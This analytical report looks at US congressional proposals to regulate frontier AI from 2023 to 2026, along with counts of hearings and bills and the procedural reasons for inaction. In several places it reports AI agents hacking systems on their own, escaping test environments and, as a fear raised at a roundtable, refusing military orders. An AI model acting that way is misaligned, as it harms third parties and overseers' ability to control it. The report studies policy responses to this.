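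Most of the framework's other provisions disappeared, including watermarks, human review of important decisions, and licenses for facial recognition. Hawley pursued the right to sue through the AI LEAD Act, a separate bill with Durbin. The Risk Evaluation Act had the same weakness as the framework. It required developers to take part in testing but did not require their models to pass.

A year later the bill had still not had a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September 2026 that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders to hold one. The senators wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

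### What brought attention back

The lawyer Charlie Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was much better at hacking than earlier systems. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found the change most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who for months had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

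In July an OpenAI model hacked another system on its own. Soon afterwards, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the government order a shutdown or restrictions (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By October Brett Guthrie, whose House committee handles much of the AI legislation, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue."

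In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. Solender credits these warnings with reviving existing proposals and prompting new ones. Lieu privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel." Schiff (2026) said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress had failed on social media and could not fail again. Blumenthal had said the same in 2023.

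In July 2023, Amodei asked senators to prepare for a danger he expected in two or three years, but he could share few details of the tests behind his forecast. In 2026, members of Congress could point to break-ins by AI models that had already happened. When Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, helped announce the SAFE AI Act that November, she complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

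A law that applied only at release, like the license to deploy that Smith recommended in 2023, would apply too late to prevent an agent from escaping a test environment before release. One of the main differences between the 2026 bills is whether they apply before release.

Polls also gave members of Congress a reason to act. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

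Polls had also favored a pause in 2023, but Congress had not acted, so public opinion alone can't explain the revival. It may have mattered more in an election year. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country." But nearly everyone can agree on guardrails without agreeing on a single requirement, as Schumer's guests had shown when they all raised their hands.

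### The FRONTIER Act, before and after

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, ran to 269 pages. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but that it overrode state laws so broadly that it would do more harm than good as written. On 23 July the two members introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this took only seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

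The July bill used the same threshold of 10^26 calculations as the Risk Evaluation Act, and then added requirements as a company's revenue and spending grew. According to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would have worked roughly as follows:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, no later than the day it deployed the model, and would tell a new Under Secretary about critical safety incidents.
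- Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally.
- Very large developers would need checks by independent organizations that the Under Secretary licensed and supervised.

The tiers addressed a worry that Altman and Smith had both raised in 2023, that rules written for the leading companies would crush smaller ones. Blumenthal and Hawley had wanted to license developers, but Obernolte and Trahan's bill would instead license the people who inspect them.

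Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which supports this approach, argued that nobody could write perfect rules for a technology that changes so quickly. In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, he said that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world results, would work better. Testing methods could then improve without a new act of Congress. But if developers can choose among competing verifiers, the verifiers have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The plan therefore depends on how willing the Under Secretary is to revoke a license.

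The July bill set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which both the federal government and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce. A company that broke one rule for a year would owe at most $365 million, a small sum compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had planned to spend on data centers. The government's power to suspend a model was a bigger threat than the fines. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favored the bill, noted that this power covered a model's development as well as its deployment.

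FAI also described a much narrower override of state law than the one in June. The federal rules would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but states would generally have kept their authority over how people deployed and used AI. California's SB 53 covers incident reports and risk disclosures, so other states would have found it hard to pass similar laws.

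Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with the MONITOR and SAFE AI acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the article calls a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. 18 months earlier, the House had voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

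Trahan's version is the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It has also lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte. Trahan says she is still talking to him, but he has not formally joined the new bill, perhaps partly because it drops preemption. Many Republicans had wanted a single national standard above all.

### Licensing returns in the MONITOR Act

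Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the verification, as in Trahan's bill.

This proposal is the closest of the 2026 proposals to what Altman and Graham discussed in May 2023, and to the prior approval that Altman called disastrous in 2025. It is narrower than the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, which also required licenses for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, but it goes further by clearly requiring approval before release.

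A license for release would not cover a model's use inside the company. If the summer's incidents are the reason for acting, a regulator would also want some authority over models that a company is still testing or already uses for its own research.

### The SAFE AI Act and the speed of development

Jacobs and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill, so this proposal is at an earlier stage than its detail might suggest.

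Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The government would test models itself, through evaluators working inside the companies, before developers deployed them publicly or internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This settles whether a model could fail, which the 2023 framework and the Risk Evaluation Act left open.

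The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The 2023 framework allowed lawsuits over many kinds of harm but didn't say how to divide responsibility between the developer and the business using its model. The SAFE AI Act would settle that question for these unintended actions. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, the hospital could hold the developer responsible. In 2023, Russell had wanted a similar rule for developers of open models.

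Its most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grew, or on what went into developing them. The center could also require "meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors. Cruz had already called the center radical in 2024, when it was named the AI Safety Institute and could only give voluntary advice.

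The draft comes closer than any other bill to the pause letter's request while leaving companies free to keep working. The letter asked every lab to stop at the same level for the same six months. Under the draft, a regulator could set a slower pace for one company and revise it as the evidence changed, which addresses Altman's objection that nobody would know what to do when the six months ended. But a limit on capabilities has the same drawback as Altman's capability threshold, because a company may learn that it has exceeded the limit only after building the model.

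The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would not have to follow most of it until July 2028.

Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy was pleased that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The Future of Life Institute and other organizations had also sought this freedom for states in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), listed it as one of three minimum requirements, along with binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. The organizations did not ask for a pause. The SAFE AI Act largely meets the three requirements, but the revised FRONTIER Act lacks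 binding standards set by the government.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and again called for a pause and a ban.

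The bill would put into law roughly what the Future of Life Institute called for in its superintelligence statement a year earlier. To address the statement's main problem, which is how to recognize superintelligence before someone has finished building it, Sanders and Casar would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. Developers may be able to get very close to superintelligence legally if the list of traits is short, but a long list may cover products that people already use, which is the complaint in Reason's headline.

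| Proposal | Who would oversee developers | What they could stop | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Outside experts, with governments stepping in if labs refused | Training beyond GPT-4, for at least six months | Over 31,000 signatories |
| Bipartisan Framework (2023) | New independent body | Unlicensed general-purpose and high-risk models | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Release by developers who refuse to take part in testing | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
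| FRONTIER Act (revised, 2026) | Commerce Department regulator, with independent verifiers | Models judged dangerous | Trahan (D) |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Commerce Department regulator, with independent verifiers | Release of advanced models without approval | Schiff (D) |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, 2026) | Commerce Department regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Unsafe models, including internal ones, and growth beyond set limits | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
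| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Superintelligence, its "precursors" and advanced development | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |

### Weaker alternatives

Other drafts would give companies more of what they wanted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the government to block models, but would also override state AI laws. John Thune, now the majority leader, was also reportedly working on a bill with Klobuchar, his partner on the 2024 transparency bill. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, thought in October that it was a long way from a deal.

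Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. Amodei had told senators in 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests. Hashim is a critic of the draft, but if he is right about its effect, the draft is hard to reconcile with that testimony.

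Even the stronger bills contain much that companies had come to accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus that frontier developers should write and publish safety plans, as some states already required. The serious disagreements are over judging whether a plan is good enough and deciding what happens if it isn't.

### Trump, the elections and the calendar

On 14 September, during the revival, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX." He found it suspicious that an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation," and signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*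 (2026) described consensus as elusive on the same day that Solender wrote about rare bipartisanship. Both descriptions were accurate because a few pairs of members from opposite parties had agreed, but their leaders had not.

Trump's position varied. In early October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A month later Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

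Although the president objects to regulation, his administration has begun to ask for some of what the witnesses recommended in 2023. The task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to new models. Without a law, however, the president or a successor can drop the policy at any time.

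Hashim and Irwin reported that, before the midterms, some Democrats feared Republicans would push through their own bill between the election and the new Congress. Republicans had not done so by 4 December. The Democrats won both chambers, but the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan, Schiff, Sanders and the others will have to reintroduce their bills in the new one.

Few of their proposals had gone far in committee anyway. The House referred the July FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no further action as of September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the most heated AI hearings of early December, both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China. The sponsors of the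 SAFE AI Act, meanwhile, were still asking experts for comments on their text.

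## What counts of hearings, bills and testimony show

After 2023, Congress turned to different aspects of AI, but there is little evidence that members talked about AI less or passed fewer laws on it. Committees heard from more than five times as many AI witnesses in 2025 as in 2022, and Congress had never passed many AI laws to begin with. In the first half of 2025, hearings were mostly about competing with China, powering data centers and putting AI to use. Hardly any were about the rules for developers that Blumenthal's subcommittee had discussed in 2023.

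### How much Congress talked about AI

Stanford HAI's AI Index counts witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, gives 5 witnesses in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. The number fell in 2024, then rose to 102 in 2025.

The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counted AI bills and mentions of AI in committee reports. Members proposed 171 AI bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022. Committee reports, which explain a bill or present a committee's findings, mentioned AI 136 times in 2023 and 2024, up 83.8% from the previous two years.

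| Year | Witnesses at AI hearings | AI bills proposed in Congress | AI mentions in committee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about the same as 2022 | – | 74 for 2021–22 |
| 2022 | 18 | roughly 80 (estimate) | 74 for 2021–22 |
| 2023 | 131 | 171 | 136 for 2023–24 |
| 2024 | below 102 | 221 | 136 for 2023–24 |
| 2025 | 102 | – | – |

The witness series counts people, so the number of hearings has to be estimated. The Judiciary subcommittee's six AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 had 21 witnesses, an average of 3.5 each. If that average was typical, Congress held about 37 AI hearings in 2023 and 29 in 2025.

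That was a lot for a new subject but a small part of what Congress does. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected records of 32,697 hearings from January 1997 to January 2024, an average of about 1,200 a year. On these rough figures, AI took up about 3% of hearings even in 2023. Congress held about four times as many hearings on climate, energy and the environment that year (156, according to a count cited in *CoCoHD*).

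The drop in 2024 may have been larger than the witness counts show. Schumer's forums in late 2023, which included more than 150 experts, were not hearings, so Stanford probably left them out. Counting those experts would more than double the number of people who spoke to Congress about AI in 2023. The election could also explain some of the drop, since members spend less time in Washington when they are campaigning.

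Counts of AI hearings based on official transcripts can also show a decline that didn't happen. Hiray and colleagues warn that the government can take months or even years to publish a hearing's transcript, so these counts will be too low for the most recent years.

### Why bill counts disagree

Counts of AI bills in the 2023–2024 Congress differ widely, though all of them can be correct. Stanford's yearly figures add up to 392. In a research poster from fall 2024, a student identified 365, of which four passed. Other tallies give just over 150, with none passed.

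As with the counts from before 2023, these counts probably differ mainly in what they treat as an AI bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that the term AI covers things as different as facial recognition and chatbots. The legal definition that Congress adopted in 2020 includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people have set, which, read literally, could include a spam filter.

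State figures have the same problem. Thierer's figure of more than 1,000 AI bills in early 2025 is similar to one the Congressional Research Service cites from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The conference counts every bill that mentions AI, including commemorative resolutions and proposals for task forces. States still passed many more AI laws than Congress. Stanford counted 49 state laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025.

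Trackers also have different purposes. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts federal bills into five categories by intent, which requires someone to decide what each bill is for. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers only active bills, so it would be a poor guide to how many bills members had introduced. The student's total is a little below Stanford's, probably in part because the Congress had not yet ended when the student counted.

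Counts of AI laws differ mainly because analysts treat AI measures inside the annual defense bill differently. If Congress copies a bill's text into the defense bill, the original appears to have failed even though its contents became law. An analyst could count the defense act of December 2025 as one AI law, count its nearly two dozen AI measures separately, or leave it out because it was not mainly about AI. Stanford HAI cites the defense act as an example when it warns that its own figures may be too low.

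A change in method can lower the number of laws counted. Stanford's 2025 edition counted 27 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2024. Its 2026 edition counted 25, although it also covered 2025. Stanford HAI attributes such differences to a new methodology.

"Passed" can also be ambiguous, since it may mean that only one chamber passed the bill. The House passed at least four narrow AI bills between November 2025 and February 2026, including the AI for Main Street Act.

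Only a small share of AI bills become law, whichever way analysts count them. Passing more of them might still not have produced strict rules, because many contained none. The Congressional Research Service found that much of the legislation proposed from 2023 to mid-2025 emphasized voluntary guidelines, best practices and reports on tests that companies ran themselves.

### What happened to 150 bills

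To find out where AI bills stop in the legislative process, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 bills from Congress's website, dating from 2017 to August 2025, and sorted them by subject and by how far each had advanced. They presented the results in a poster, "Why is there no AI Safety Law in the United States?", at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

They found that 89 of the 150 bills, or 59%, had stalled in committee. Another 26 had seen no action since their introduction, 14 had expired, and 13 were on a calendar waiting for a vote. Three had passed, none of them on AI safety, and Congress had declined one. These categories leave four bills unaccounted for.

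Khan and colleagues also calculated an "action rate," the share of bills that Congress had either passed or declined. They report 4.23% for AI bills and 6.25% for all bills. The AI figure does not match their published data, which show four bills out of 150, or 2.7%. Both AI figures are below the rate for all bills, at which Congress would have decided about nine of the 150.

Even the corrected rate somewhat understates the success of AI bills. The sample includes bills from the Congress that began in January 2025, which still had more than 16 months to pass them when the data ended. Also, if Congress had copied a bill into a defense act, the original could still be counted as a failure.

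The poster's most surprising result is that bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. Khan and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how each feature of a bill changes the odds of an outcome, to test 12 possible predictors of stalling, including the subject, the sponsor's party and whether the bill was bipartisan. Only the number of sponsors stood out. They suggest that a broad coalition leads to more debate, which slows a bill down.

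This is weak evidence. A study that tests 12 features has a good chance of finding one that seems to matter just by luck. Khan and colleagues say they corrected for this, which would normally require a p-value below about 0.004. But the p-value for sponsors was 0.027, and the published values do not appear to have been adjusted already.

The result could also come from how the bills were categorized. The poster doesn't make clear which bills counted as not having stalled. They may include the 26 bills that saw no action at all, many of which probably had few sponsors. If so, extra sponsors might have helped a bill move from no action to a committee, and that move would have been classed as stalling.

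The finding that most bills stopped in committee is much safer, because it depends only on counting.

### Who testified, and what they assumed

Witness counts don't measure what the witnesses told Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the testimony in all six of the Judiciary subcommittee's "Oversight of A.I." hearings. The first three took place in May, July and September 2023. The others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders.

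Rachel Leach analyzed 15 hours of testimony, first sorting the witnesses by the interests they represented. Leach then grouped statements, usually about three lines long, into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that people in the room shared and that might serve the industry. Leach identified three such beliefs.

Senators and witnesses described large potential benefits from AI. Altman told senators in May that AI might one day help address climate change and cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses," without Altman's qualification. Even Russell, who wanted strict rules, estimated the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

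Dally of Nvidia and Senator Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Leach thinks this belief that AI is inevitable led Blumenthal to dismiss a pause because it wouldn't happen, without considering whether it should.

**American AI serves American values.** Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that strengthened open societies. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation.

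Leach argues that these assumptions made present harms look like an acceptable tradeoff and strong regulation look futile or un-American. Leach connects the assumptions to the large number of witnesses from technology companies.

The paper is inconsistent about that number. Leach gives 21 witnesses in the description of the method but later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants." The appendix lists 21 people. Eight of them (38%) have only a technology industry label. Another three, including Marcus and Bengio, have both an industry label and an academic or research one, which brings the share to 52%. Including two more who used to work in the industry raises it to 62%.

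The broadest figure is misleading because it includes people, such as Marcus, who had become prominent critics of AI companies. It is fair to say that technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses but not an overwhelming majority.

Companies supplied a smaller share of AI witnesses in Congress as a whole. Stanford HAI puts industry's share at 27% in 2023 and 2024, up from 13% in 2017 and 2018. In the Congress that began in 2025, it reached 37%, while academics fell to 15% and government witnesses to 10%. Stanford calls industry the largest group, though the "other" category, which includes nonprofits and some of the companies' critics, had 38%. That category's share also grew between 2023 and 2025.

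Leach begins by arguing that AI models only copy patterns and that talk of general intelligence is mostly hype. That view affects the paper's conclusions, including its description of the benefits as a "misunderstanding", and an analysis of testimony can't show whether the view is correct. A reader who expects AI to become very powerful could accept every quotation and still conclude that the senators had understood the witnesses well.

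Another problem is that Leach coded the passages alone. In studies of this kind, two people often code the same passages separately to see whether they agree. Leach also gives examples of each theme without saying how often it came up or how many statements pointed the other way. These examples can show that senators and witnesses voiced the three beliefs, but not that those beliefs dominated the hearings.

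Showing that senators got their beliefs from the companies is harder still. Altman's version of the curing cancer example came first, which fits that explanation, but Booker used the genie phrase in May, before Dally testified in September. Blumenthal also had other sources, including the experts and executives he met outside the hearings.

The assumptions also did not stop senators from proposing strict rules. Altman proposed licensing, and Blumenthal and Hawley wanted it even for models like GPT-4, although Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

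Leach's quotations are more useful for dating the change in subject. They show that rivalry with China already came up at the May 2023 hearing, under a Democratic chair. It began to appear in hearing titles in 2025.

### From oversight to competition

*Hearings*, an anonymous and incomplete online tracker, lists 12 hearings about AI in 2025. Other sources add eight more. The R Street Institute describes three at which Thierer testified, K&L Gates' *AI Updates* (2025) covers another four, and Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025) adds one on schools. If Congress held about 29 AI hearings that year, these 20 are roughly two-thirds of the total.

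Ten of the 20 hearings took place by early June. None of their titles referred to a harm caused by AI or a duty for its developers. Several were about national strength, including Cruz's "Winning the AI Race," a House hearing on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one on energy and "American Global Competitiveness." Others covered data centers' demand for electricity, the military's use of AI in cyber operations, and how federal agencies could adopt AI.

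One of the ten hearings, held on 21 May, had "AI Regulation" in its title, but Thierer's account shows that it was meant to examine whether European rules and state laws were holding American companies back.

The other ten hearings, from July to December, were more mixed. Four were about harm or possible harm: one on AI companies' use of copyrighted works, two on chatbots, and one on AI and biosecurity. Hawley chaired the subcommittee that held the copyright hearing and the first chatbot hearing. Another hearing, on finance, was billed as covering both "guardrails and growth." JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* describes the scrutiny of chatbots as broad and bipartisan.

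For a while, Congress stopped holding hearings on general rules for AI developers. When oversight returned, it mostly concerned particular harms, such as those to children and authors, so competition did not simply replace it.

The contrast with earlier years is also less sharp than the two Altman hearings suggest. Blumenthal's six hearings were the work of only one subcommittee. In January 2024 the House Administration Committee planned a hearing on AI "Innovations within the Legislative Branch," according to Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024*. That June, Martin Heinrich, one of the two Democrats behind the Senate roadmap, chaired a hearing on AI's "Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance," as Tech Policy Press's transcript shows.

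Hearing titles are also an imperfect guide to what people say, because the chair usually chooses them. At two hearings, speakers raised subjects that the titles did not suggest. At the April hearing on data centers, the senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost of Florida, raised civil liberties, copyright and the environment, Freshfields reported. At the military hearing, witnesses warned that pursuing artificial general intelligence could create tensions like those of the nuclear arms race, according to K&L Gates.

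BGR Group found that by October 2025 almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing legislation on AI. This probably helped to change what the hearings were about, because an energy committee will ask about power plants and an education committee about classrooms, whichever party is in charge. But Freshfields wrote in May that Congress "isn't yet moving legislation," and K&L Gates likewise saw strong interest in AI without formal legislative momentum.

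The tracker lists 13 hearings on AI from January to April 2026, more than it lists for all of 2025. Six belonged to a House series on workers and schools called "Building an AI-Ready America." Two were about electricity, and three were about competition with China or security risks from Chinese technology. None of the 13 titles mentioned rules for the companies building the most capable models.

Some members were nevertheless thinking about the dangers again. On 16 April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI's potential, and the discussion "took a turn toward the existential" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). Members of both parties described fears ranging from federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data to AI refusing military orders on moral grounds. The House hearing the tracker lists for that day was titled "China's Campaign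 to Steal America's AI Edge."

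## Explanations from procedure, timing and party control

Most AI bills stop in committee, but so do most bills on any subject. An explanation of why the momentum of 2023 faded has to cover why Congress passed no law on AI developers while interest was high and why it then turned to other aspects of AI. Analysts have blamed the design of Congress, an old deadlock over state laws and lawsuits, President Biden's decision to act without Congress, and the 2024 election.

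### Many committees and a few gatekeepers

AI affects so many industries that many congressional committees can claim some jurisdiction over it. In *Governance at a Crossroads*, a 2025 Harvard working paper, Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues traced 150 AI bills from the 2023–2024 Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee received 33, and no other Senate committee received more than eight. In the House, 20 went to Energy and Commerce and 15 to Science, Space, and Technology. Committees sent only 17 of the 150 on to the full House or Senate.

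This division of labor was a particular problem for licensing. The Judiciary subcommittee held the hearings, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025) describes the full Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction as the Justice Department and the civil rights side of homeland security. Hawley and Blumenthal's Section 230 bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Ted Cruz was the senior Republican, and a bill to create an AI regulator might well have gone there too.

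Party leaders are another obstacle because they decide what reaches the floor. One congressional staff member told Carvão and colleagues that AI policy was "deeply controlled by leadership in both houses." The researchers also found little sense of urgency. Another staff member said Congress was most comfortable reacting to "a rupture or big problem," and many policymakers thought AI had not yet caused one.

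A few senators can stop a bill even when it has committee approval and broad industry support. The Future of AI Innovation Act had both in 2024, but Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that it was left out of the defense bill after Cruz and a few other Republicans pushed back. Its sponsors revived it in February 2026.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on barriers to AI regulation, blames much the same features of American government: a separately elected president, two strong chambers and the committee system. It contrasts the United States with the European Union, where legislation is easier to pass.

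Congress enacted only a small share of all bills in 2023 and 2024, which probably explains most of the AI bills' failure. It enacted 3% of the bills introduced in those years, compared with 7% in each of the two previous Congresses. At 3%, four or five of the 150 AI bills would have become law. Carvão and colleagues counted none, though they treated AI measures inside the defense bill separately.

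A policy adviser said that almost no bill passes the first time and that an idea usually takes two to five years to mature. By that estimate, the licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in September 2023 would still be within the usual range until autumn 2028.

But the Senate had much the same rules in 2025 as in 2023, so procedure can't explain why the subject of hearings changed. It also can't explain why Blumenthal and Hawley didn't introduce a licensing bill that opponents could have blocked. And in December 2024, the same month the Commerce Committee's main AI bills failed, the Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent.

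### Preemption and lawsuits

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks AI legislation is "haunted by the ghosts" of the privacy bills that failed. Both parties wanted a federal privacy law, but they disagreed about how far it should override state laws and who should be liable for violations. Thierer expects the same disputes to obstruct any broad AI law, because almost every version has to settle who is liable when somebody misuses a system.

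The two disputes are hard to settle separately because each side wants what the other is least willing to concede. Companies gain most from a federal law that replaces the state laws they already have to follow. Supporters of those state laws will give them up only for federal rules that are at least as strong, and many also want a right to sue.

AI legislation followed this pattern almost from the start. In 2023 IBM wanted federal preemption of state law without a private right of action, while Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a private right of action without preemption. The same disputes came up again over their Section 230 bill and the moratorium on state AI laws.

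Delay makes a deal harder. Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction* notes that states with privacy laws want to keep both their standards and the power to enforce them. States will likely want the same for each new AI law they pass. Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* describes a cycle in which Congress hesitates, other countries act and then states do. One example is net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. California passed its own net neutrality law after federal regulators repealed theirs in 2018.

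In one way AI was harder to legislate on than privacy, because the disagreements did not follow party lines. Two Republicans showed this: Hawley was the Senate's strongest supporter of lawsuits against AI companies, and Marsha Blackburn helped to defeat her own party's moratorium on state AI laws.

However, the bills that came closest to passing in 2024 failed even though they avoided both disputes. They would have supported testing, research and voluntary standards without overriding state laws or letting anyone sue. The argument over them was mostly about the AI Safety Institute. Thierer treats the institute's powers as a separate problem, and thought in 2025 that Congress might find the institute easier to endorse now that the Trump administration had changed its name and purpose.

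### Biden's agreements with the companies

On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified, Biden met seven AI companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the fact sheet. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They also promised to help outsiders report flaws, develop watermarks or similar tools, and publicly disclose their systems' abilities and limitations.

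The witnesses in May had asked for many of these commitments, but the government could not punish a company for breaking them. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that the companies had not said how test results would affect their decisions to release a model. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework had a similar gap.

The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reported that Blumenthal commended the administration at the July hearing for recognizing the need to act, but he still wanted enforceable laws.

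### The executive order of October 2023

Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed an executive order that gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks. For developers, the most important part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the companies had to describe

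- their training plans and how they protected the training from sophisticated threats
- who held the model's weights and how they were keeping them secure
- the results of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication

Until the department set its own conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power. A cluster counted if, among other things, it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed it would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs are slower because they never use all of a cluster's capacity.

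Altman had warned that any such threshold would have to change, and the Commerce Department could revise this one without a new act of Congress. But the order required much less than the license Altman had proposed. Companies had to tell the government what they were doing, but it gave the government no power to block a release.

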